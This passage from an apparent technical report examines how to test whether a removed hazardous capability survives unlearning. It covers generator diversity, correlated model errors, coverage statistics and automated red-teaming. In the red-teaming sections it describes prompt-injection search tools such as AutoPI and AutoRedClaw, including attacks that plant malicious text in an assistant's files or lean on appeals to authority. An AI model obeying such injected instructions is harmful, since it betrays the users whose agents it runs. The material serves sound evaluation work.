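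The mean similarity in the example with two groups is 0.49. If every pair in a suite had a similarity of 0.49, the mean would be the same but the Vendi score would be about 20, so the mean alone can't distinguish two repeated ideas from a hundred loosely related ones. However, rare items barely affect the Vendi score. If 99 probes are identical and one is completely different, the score is 1.06, even if only that one probe would reveal a surviving capability.

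### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claim about repetition is that models repeat one another as well as themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the original answers and repeated the main example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 mostly newer models.

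| | Jiang and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of one model's answers to the same request | Above 0.8 on average in 79% of cases | 0.805 on average, for metaphors on twelve topics |
| Metaphors for time | Two visible groups, a large one around "river" and a smaller one around "weaver" | "River" in 80.5% of answers, with a long tail of other images |
| Baseline | Answers to different requests, with a similarity of 0.1–0.2 | Different ideas in answer to the same request, with a median of 0.70–0.72 |
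| Pairs with a similarity above 0.8 | 61.2% of answers to the same request | 20–32% of pairs that express different ideas |
| Changes without retraining | A sampling method meant to add variety left most of the similarity in place | Rewording the request raised measured variety |

The dispute is mainly about which baseline to use. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a tone, which raises their similarity whether or not they express the same idea. Almost any such pair looks alike when compared with answers to unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and these often passed 0.8 similarity too. The original pairs still passed it about two to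 three times as often, so some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

Neither group had a usable human baseline. People might choose the river as often as the models did, because it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

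The claim of two groups was less well supported. Of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

The remaining evidence shows a strong preference for one idea and an excess similarity of uncertain size. It is unknown whether people would have given more varied answers to these requests, but this matters less to a test developer than how the answers are distributed. A long tail means that generators can produce unusual probes, though a developer may have to discard a great many common ones to find them.

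The rewording experiment also shows that measures of variety can disagree widely. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety in the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. A developer who tracked only that measure would have reported that variety nearly tripled. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

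### Would several generators help?

Using several models to write tests helps only if they miss different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

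Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more often than chance would predict, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more similar. The scores rose as models became more capable.

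Later results are also discouraging, because different models' errors are often correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on estimation questions. With a correlation of ρ, n estimates are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 of these models' estimates are worth about 1.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models in one pool failed together on 3.3% of questions, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 0.11%. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each provider.

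These studies measured the wrong answers models give, not the test questions they fail to write, and this difference partly favours the developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A test suite doesn't need a majority, because the developer can pool the probes from every generator and only one probe has to reveal the capability.

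More direct evidence on pooling shows modest gains. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 open models list 50 answers to requests with many valid answers. They scored each list by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible score for a list of that length. On requests from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%, and splitting the 50 answers between the two best models gave 25.6%. On a second set of requests, splitting did slightly worse than using one model. Picking the best model for each request in hindsight would have given 33.0%, but a program trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3%. Different generators are good at different requests, but knowing in advance which to use is hard. A developer who has the budget for a full list from each generator doesn't have to choose between them.

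Shared errors affect the scoring as well. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given, and underrates more accurate models. In a test of whether a capability has been removed, underrating is the more dangerous error because it makes the capability look weaker than it is.

### Cheap remedies and their limits

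Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to prompt the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. This raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On a poetry task, one preference-trained model kept 66.8% of its base model's variety with this method, compared with 23.8% when prompted for one poem at a time.

Zhang and colleagues also used their method to have two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on mathematics tests, compared with 34.3% when the questions were written in plain lists and 30.6% when they were written one at a time. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from asking for a list. These scores measure how useful the questions are as training data, not how well they would expose a hidden skill.

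Memory across batches has a larger effect on outright repetition. Lingo and Chhajer's full method stores every accepted item, rejects new ones that are too similar, and gives the model recent ideas to avoid and categories that are short of items. Near-duplicates among the exam questions fell from 34% to zero, and the method cost about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates. The filter partly guarantees the zero, because it uses the same similarity threshold, 0.85, that defines a near-duplicate.

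Steering the generator seems to add variety that filtering can't. In one run on packaging ideas, the filter alone left 9 clusters of ideas and the full method left 18, although such counts change a lot with the clustering settings. In tests of an unlearned model, the filter may also discard an unusual wording of a question already in the suite, the same risk as removing duplicates in YourBench. The full method also drops ideas that the generator rates as obvious, which a capability tester has no good reason to do.

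Personas and taxonomies push the generator towards types of item that someone has named in advance. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each, which improved coverage by up to five times on questions with many valid answers. But Asthana and colleagues point out that a handmade list of personas or scenarios limits variety to what its designer anticipated.

To ground generated conversations in real material, researchers in one study learned typical sequences of moves from 2,500 real tutoring conversations, sampled new sequences, and had a language model turn these into dialogue. Their sequences scored 0.145 on a measure of divergence from real ones, compared with 0.367 for conversations that a language model planned and wrote alone and 0.063 for a second set of real conversations. A classifier could still easily distinguish the finished dialogues from real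 ones. To use this approach for hazardous biology, a developer would need records of people successfully getting dangerous help from a model, and is unlikely to have many.

### Diversity is not coverage

A generated suite can be highly varied within one region of the elicitation space and miss others entirely. For example, a generator might write 1,000 plain multiple-choice questions in English, each on a different topic in biology. If the topics were completely unrelated, the Vendi score would be 1,000, but the suite would cover only one of the developer's 160 combinations of framing, language and format. If the developer instead asked a single question in all 160 ways, the suite would cover every combination, but a measure based on meaning would give a score near 1 because the probes all mean roughly the same thing.

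Other ways to elicit a capability, such as repeated attempts, tools and fine-tuning, don't appear in the text of a probe. Measuring how varied the questions are therefore can't show whether the developer tried these methods.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context and a choice of which differences matter. Coverage requires that choice too, plus a list of the regions to reach, which adding generators doesn't supply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that using several models to check software helps only with the kinds of fault that the specification covers. If a developer's description of the test doesn't include diagnosing why an experiment failed, ten varied generators working from it will probably leave that out too.

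A low diversity score is still a useful warning. If a suite was supposed to span fifty topics and its effective number of topics is 2, it barely tests most of them. But a suite can score high even if every probe falls in a region where the unlearning worked, so a high score doesn't show that the capability is gone.

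## What do red-teaming coverage figures measure?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or procedures that make a system fail. Unlike a fixed set of questions, however varied, it can adapt to what the target model does. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes an attempt, the target responds, and a program or a judge model checks whether the attempt worked. The attacker uses the result to write its next attempt.

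Most recent work of this kind concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. These tests measure the agent's tendency to follow such instructions. The same search methods can look for a supposedly removed capability by counting a success whenever the target model shows it, but the percentages from prompt injection tests don't carry over to capability tests.

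*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a search tool called AutoPI. Its attacker model receives the agent's task, the attacker's goal and a description of one technique, and writes a short text. A program puts the text where the agent will read it, runs the agent once and checks whether the goal was achieved. If it wasn't, a judge model reads the transcript and picks a reason from a fixed list, for instance that the agent treated the text as mere data. The attacker model then tries a different version of the same technique.

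Other systems train the attacker with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes several attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this narrows the search, because once one formulation works reliably, training favours close variants of it over ideas that might not work.

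### Searching for success and searching for breadth

The usual measure of a red-teaming method is its attack success rate, often the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker that maximises this rate gains nothing by trying a second technique where the first one works. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, looks for a variety of attacks instead. Damianakis and Psounis describe it as seeking an attack for every cell of a grid, with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. Ferret, from 2025, uses the same idea.

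More recent systems define breadth in other ways. ASPIRE, from 2026, counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Damianakis and Psounis report that, in its tests, a search that only built on earlier successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a rate of 40.0% but found 81. Work by He and colleagues derives strategies from the attacks themselves instead of fixing a list in advance. A model summarises the strategy behind each attack, an algorithm extracts the recurring elements, and the attacker receives a reward for attacks that these elements explain poorly.

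AutoPI works through a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with several other attack methods, including Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before the attack. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, running as an agent in about 950 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark.

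| Attacker | Scenarios with a success, at equal computing cost | Techniques with a success, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one strong opening attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the highest success rate was rather repetitive, with an appeal to authority in over 99% of its successes. The widest search succeeded in about half as many scenarios.

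The difference in breadth is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Damianakis and Psounis also wrote the list of techniques, and a search that goes through a list item by item will do well when scored against that list. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, the full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On measures of variety that don't use the list, PIMiner did at least as well as the sweep over the full set of scenarios, though the sweep led in those that the standard opening attack couldn't break.

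Success and breadth also came apart in an experiment on older models. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got into all three of its services in 85 runs, using 48 different sequences of stages. GPT-4o-mini managed this in only 56 runs but used 98 sequences. (Claude Sonnet 4 is not part of this comparison, because it ran with a different sampling setting and server errors cut short 39 of its runs.)

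The number of sequences is a crude measure of breadth because longer runs have more ways to differ, and GPT-4o-mini's runs were the longest. A more concrete difference is that GPT-4o-mini tried credentials from one service on another in 49% of its runs, while Gemini never did. A tester who had picked Gemini, the more successful attacker, would have left that approach untested.

A narrow search may also affect models that developers train on the attacks it finds. In a pilot, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, a result that Damianakis and Psounis cite. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, however, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the rate for an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

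So the narrow training helped overall. The rise for the one family could be chance, since a five-point difference between rates based on 420 cases each wouldn't be statistically significant. If the rise was real, anyone who looked only at the average would have missed it. He and colleagues also tested their reward for unfamiliar strategies. By the end of training, another unseen family succeeded 20% of the time with the reward and 25% without it, which modestly supports searching more broadly.

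### A grid with 108 cells

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage for a grid of this kind. It tests personal assistants that keep instructions, memories and skills in files between sessions. The grid has 108 cells, one for each pairing of nine risk categories, such as credential theft, with twelve attack strategies, such as overriding instructions. The researchers fill it once with "inject" attacks, which try to get malicious text into the assistant's files, and once with "trigger" attacks, which start with the text already there and try to make the assistant act on it.

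Without guidance, the generator concentrates on a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy. The system therefore counts the successes for each pairing and directs the generator towards those with fewer. Within the first 500 successes, it had covered more than 95 pairings for trigger attacks and more than 65 for inject attacks, or roughly 88% and 60% of all pairings.

These percentages depend on how finely the researchers divide the space. An attacker can target five kinds of file, and counting these separately would give 540 cells for each type of attack, more than 500 successes could fill. If the researchers instead merged the twelve strategies into three broad groups, there would be only 27 cells, and the same attacks would probably cover close to 100% of them.

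The categories can be so broad that full coverage takes very little. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report full coverage of six threat categories for GPT-OSS-20B. They define the coverage of a set of prompts A as

C(A) = (1/k) Σ_j 1[max_{p∈A} V_j(p) > τ_j]

where k is the number of categories, V_j(p) is the detector's score for category j on prompt p, and τ_j is the threshold for a success. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. With six categories, six successful prompts are enough for a perfect score, and one prompt could count towards several categories.

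Filling every cell also leaves out any strategy that isn't on the list. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a target withstands the best attack of class c. If C is the set of all classes and S the set that the evaluators tested, then

min_{c∈S} R_c ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c

Leaving out a class of attack can make the target look more robust than it is, but never less. Even AutoPI's long list leaves out strings of characters found by numerical optimisation, and its sweep uses one sub-technique at a time. Damianakis and Psounis note that a typical real injection combines three techniques.

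A search can also fill a cell without finding every successful attack in it. When AutoPI tried each sub-technique once, after a standard opening attack, it succeeded in 24.4% of scenarios. With up to three rewrites of each failed attempt, it succeeded in 42.9%. The list of techniques hadn't changed, so the extra successes came from cells the search had already tried.

Google found something similar with Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Damianakis and Psounis. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could use that technique too, but evidently didn't use it as effectively as it could have.

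Empty cells are harder to interpret because the target may be robust there, or the attacker may be bad at that technique. Three techniques never worked in AutoPI's full sweep but worked for a rival attacker against the same target, so the target's robustness can't explain all of AutoPI's empty cells.

The coverage figures from all three projects count cells with at least one success, which is a serious problem for a developer who wants to show that a capability is gone. If it is gone, coverage will be 0%, the same as if nobody had tried. The developer needs to know how many cells received enough competent attempts. Coverage also becomes uninformative when there are only a few successes. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the AutoPI study, each adaptive attacker succeeded in only four to six scenarios. The full sweep covered five of the six broad classes of technique and one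 rival covered only one, but this large difference comes from a handful of attacks.

Still, generated attacks find failures that older tests miss. Li, Hu and colleagues selected 330 of their generated cases as a benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at most 1% of the time on AgentDojo, whose attacks are fixed, but 64.7% and 62.0% of the time on the new inject cases. The researchers had kept only cases that already worked against another model, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary attack would succeed. But AgentDojo alone would have made these agents look far safer than they were. Each successful generated attack cost at most $0.10.

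Wei and colleagues found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities with their automated search, while experts working by hand found 12 with the same number of queries. This comparison favors the automated search, since people can spend much more thought on each query, and the detector was only 89% accurate. The result is still a reason to use both methods.

### Coverage in software testing

Unlike red-teamers, software testers know exactly what 100% coverage means, because they can list every line and branch of a program from its source code. Even so, high coverage is weak evidence that the tests will catch mistakes.

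Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, compared tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with tests written by people for 52 Python tasks. The generated tests ran 88.5% of the lines and the human tests ran 84.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But on the 29 tasks with a real historical bug, the generated tests caught 20 bugs and the human tests caught 5.

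The researchers had given the model the bug description and the code that fixed it, while the human tests were written before the bug was discovered or independently of it. The result therefore shows that a model can write a good test for a known fault, but not that it is better than people at finding unknown ones. A developer who gives a generator the forget set gives it a similar advantage. The generator may well write good tests for that material, but this is little evidence of whether it would find a route to the knowledge that nobody had thought of.

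Generated tests try unusual inputs less often than ordinary ones. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 results, 72.1% were usable. The usable tests tried true and false values in about 93% of the cases where they were relevant, but null inputs (missing values) in only 34.8%, empty inputs in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%.

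Tests can cover every branch of a program and still leave some kinds of input untested. Suppose a function takes one branch if its input text is null or empty and another if the text contains something. A test with empty text and a test with ordinary text will cover both branches without trying null. A filled cell in a red-teaming grid can have the same kind of gap, because one test case is enough to fill it.

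The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers' program couldn't work out the value of 29.3% of the inputs. Better prompting also raised coverage. GPT-5.4 covered 33% of the relevant null cases when it wrote tests directly from the code, and 69% when it planned the tests first and then received feedback on which deliberate faults they had missed.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often the tests detected a failure in the code that handles errors. By their measure, the tests did so only 10% of the time. A standard tool gave a higher figure of 44.5%, but it could create suitable faults for fewer than half of these pieces of code and left the rest out of the calculation. A red-teaming report could be misleading in the same way if it left out cells in which the generator refused to write an attack.

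### When can success rates be compared?

Developers often compare success rates before and after a change to a model, or between two models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons are unsound. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate, and if each rate validly measures its quantity.

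Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, as one example, a published study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2, an old model. The first attack had 392 tries at each request and the second had only one. Even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so this difference could account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its answers more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated attack in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

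The requests used in red-teaming may not test what they're meant to test. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten concerned political activities. Only one of those ten requests clearly broke the policy the set was based on, and two clearly didn't.

Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two models where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

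TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of error on the two models, it gives one a rate of 60% and the other 46%.

False positives distort coverage even more than success rates, because one is enough to fill a cell. Suppose a target never fails, the judge wrongly reports a success 2% of the time, and the attacker makes 50 attempts in each of 108 cells. The measured success rate will be about 2%, but about 64% of the cells will appear to contain a success. Programs that check whether a file has changed, like those in AutoRedClaw, should make fewer of these errors than a model that judges free text. A judge that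 recognises only half of the real successes halves the measured success rate and may miss a rare success.

The choice of cases also affects these figures. He and colleagues found the most successful attack against each of several defences and averaged the success rates. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but to save computing time they ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Adaptive attacks are probably stronger, but some of the difference may come from this selection.

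These objections don't apply to every use of red-teaming. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it can also provide an existence proof, which needs only one clear success.

### What a coverage report should state

A reader can interpret a coverage figure only if the report states what space the search covered, what access the attacker had, how many attempts it made, how often the judge was wrong and when the search stopped. AutoPI and AutoRedClaw both report coverage of attack techniques, but they differ on most of these points.

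| | Damianakis and Psounis (AutoPI) | Li, Hu and colleagues (AutoRedClaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques | 9 risks and 12 strategies, for each of two types of attack |
| Access | Sees the agent's task and the transcript of each attempt, but not the weights | Can plant text in the agent's environment, or starts with its files already compromised |
| Budget | Up to 529 attempts per scenario for the full sweep | 1,500 generated samples |
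| Deciding what counts | The benchmark's own checks for success, and a model that labels techniques | Automatic checks of files and application records for success, and the strategy assigned to the generator |
| Stopping rule | First success in each scenario | Coverage reported after 500 successes |

Coverage figures depend on sorting attacks into the right cells as well as on judging correctly whether they succeed. In a trial of AutoPI's labelling model, 89% of the sub-technique labels it gave were correct, and it gave 87% of the labels it should have. AutoRedClaw's validation steps check that an attack can work, but not that it uses its assigned strategy.

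For a removed capability, the report should also give the number of attempts in each cell. If the attacker makes 8,000 attempts across the developer's 160 combinations of framing, language and format, it could make 50 in each cell, or one in each of 159 cells and 7,841 in the last. Both searches reach all 160 cells, but the second barely tests most of them. The report should list the generator's refusals separately, since a refusal is not an attempt.

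The stopping rule affects what can be learned from the remaining cells. AutoPI tried the techniques its designers thought most promising first and moved on after one success, so some later techniques may look ineffective only because the search rarely reached them. This approach saves money when the aim is to find a failure, but measuring how widely a capability survives requires searching beyond the first success. If there are no successes, fixing the number of attempts per cell in advance prevents the developer from stopping as soon as the results look reassuring.

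## What follows when every test comes back negative?

Suppose the developer with the unlearned biology model replaces the four-option questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with 10,000 open-ended tasks from a generator, and the target model fails them all. This is the best possible result for a test of this size, and under ideal conditions simple arithmetic shows how much it rules out.

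Let p be the chance that the target succeeds on the next probe from this generator. If the probes are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the developer can reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. So if 10,000 probes all come back negative, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.03%.

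The same equation applies after release. If the true rate is 0.03%, another 10,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The developer therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that users will succeed at least once if they make as many attempts as the test included.

Scoring errors weaken the bound. If the judge recognises only half of the real successes, the bound doubles to 0.06%, because the test limits only the rate of successes that the judge recognises. The bound also doesn't show how successes are spread across phrasings. A rate of 0.03% could mean that three phrasings in 10,000 work every time, or that every phrasing works three times in 10,000.

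### How much testing would be enough?

If the developer wants 95% confidence that N random attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, it must show that p, the chance of success per attempt, is below about 0.05/N. This takes about 58 probes, all negative, for each expected attempt, or about 580,000 probes for 10,000 attempts. Writing the probes would cost about $290 at the rate Lingo and Chhajer paid to generate exam questions, $0.50 per 1,000, though running the target and scoring its answers would cost more. Model-written probes are cheap enough to make moderate claims of this kind affordable.

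The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software, where the targets are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. One copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

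Their calculations include an exception. A system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on an input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days of testing. The time needed depends on how many tests the developer can run for each real use. A language model with a few hundred vetted users may be close to this exception, while a popular chatbot is not.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

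t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This gives a 50% chance that the system will last the same length of time again. By the same reasoning, the developer with 10,000 clean probes should expect a 50% chance of a success in the next 10,000. The figure is lower than 95% because it averages over all the success rates that the test doesn't rule out, while the 95% applies to the highest of them.

Without other evidence, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure needs a billion hours of testing. With less testing, the observer needs a strong prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to make the same claim about a million hours must practically have believed it before testing. For a removed capability, that belief would have to come from other evidence, such as how the developer removed it.

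Repairing each failure and testing again gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If one test elicits the capability and the developer repeats the unlearning, the result is a different model, so the developer can't simply add the old negative results to the new ones.

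### When the probes repeat

The bound of 3/n assumes independent probes, but generators tend to return to the same ideas. Suppose the 10,000 probes consist of 100 ideas with 100 variations each. The correction for correlated errors between models also works here, within each idea. With m probes per idea and a correlation of ρ between their results, the suite is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent probes.

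| Correlation within an idea | Effective number of probes | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 50 times as high as the developer thought. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, but an example shows why its answer is sensible here. Suppose 3% of the ideas the generator might use would expose the capability, and half the probes on each of those ideas succeed. The overall success rate is then 1.5%, but a suite that draws only 100 ideas has about a 5% chance of missing every idea that works. Other patterns with the same correlation would give a bound below 1.5%, so 1.5% is the cautious figure.

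Writing more variations hardly helps, and the developer would gain far more from new ideas. With 1,000 probes on each of the same 100 ideas, the developer would have 100,000 probes, but the effective number would rise only from 198 to 200.

When every probe fails, the developer can't estimate the correlation between probes, ρ, because the results don't vary. Measuring ρ on the model before unlearning is better than assuming it is zero, but unlearning may have changed it, for instance by suppressing whole topics in some cases and only certain wordings in others.

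### Estimating what the generator has yet to produce

The developer can also ask how likely the generator is to come up with something new. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic answer, the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953. It requires sorting the probes into types, such as topics, and counting the types that appear exactly once, f₁. The chance that the next probe belongs to a type not yet seen is then about

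f₁ / n

Let q_i be the probability that the generator writes a probe of type i. After n probes, the expected chance that the next one is of a new type is Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^n, because that type must have been missing from all n. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^(n−1), which is almost the same. For example, if 50 of 1,000 questions are each the only one on their topic, the next question has roughly a 5% chance of being on a new topic.

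In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing. Ecologists use it to estimate undiscovered species. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs to make it crash. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library for a week, and each distinct path through the program counted as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

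AFL found no crashes. Since a crash would also count as a new species, the Good-Turing estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. This bound is much looser than 3/n, which would give about 5 in 100 million if the inputs were independent, but AFL creates new inputs by altering earlier ones. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful as a sign of whether the search is still finding new species.

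A related formula estimates how many species exist in total from the number seen once and the number seen twice. At 12 hours, it implied that AFL had found 78% of the paths within its reach. By the end of the week, the estimated total had dropped, which raised the 12-hour share to about 91%. The earlier estimate erred on the safe side because it understated how much AFL had found, but other estimates understated how much it would still find. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that AFL would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15th minute, but it reached 83.3%. AFL builds on its own discoveries, so one lucky input can lead it to a large unexplored part of the program. An adaptive attacker model might do the same.

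The main limit of the estimate, when used to test for a removed capability, is that it covers only what the same generator would write next under the same instructions. *NOVA* (2026) states this restriction for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, and Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only within the fuzzer's search space. If a generator never writes probes on diagnosing failed experiments, that subject adds nothing to f₁.

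Repetition can even make the result look better. In the suite with 100 ideas and 100 variations of each, no idea appears only once, so the estimate is zero. A developer might conclude that the generator has covered everything, when it may produce very few ideas.

The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the probes into types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text by its form, which puts paraphrases in separate types and raises f₁. Grouping by meaning would lower f₁. Neither choice is obviously right for an unlearned model, because its answers can depend on wording. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from types with no examples to types with too few, which suits a developer who needs several competent attempts at each type.

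Even for a fixed generator and a fixed way of sorting, the guaranteed margin of error is wide. A general result quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts it, at 95% confidence, at

1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n)

For 10,000 probes this is about 5 percentage points, so the true chance of something new could in principle be 5% even when the estimate is zero. Typical errors are smaller, but the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution.

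These bounds also require the developer to fix the sample size in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, remove this requirement with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − X)

where X is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. While the true chance is at or above u, the odds don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Once the gambler has $20, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence. If λ is 1 and no failures appear, this takes about 3/u tests, the same as the simple bound. The full method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, so it needs somewhat more.

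The researchers tested the method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. In repeated random draws, the 95% bound held throughout in 97.3% of trials, and it was tighter than bounds based on Good-Turing. But the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. It also treats trivial and catastrophic new failures alike.

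### Forecasting successes too rare to observe

The probability that an attempt will succeed can be much more informative than a single failed attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict rare successes from a small test. They had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous substances, and measured how likely the target was to give a particular harmful answer to each request. In most experiments, they calculated this from the probabilities the target assigned to each word of the answer, without waiting for the target to produce it.

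The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest probabilities. With p as the probability for a request, they define a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that the score of the top 1-in-n request rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test of, say, 1,000 requests, and extend it to 90,000.

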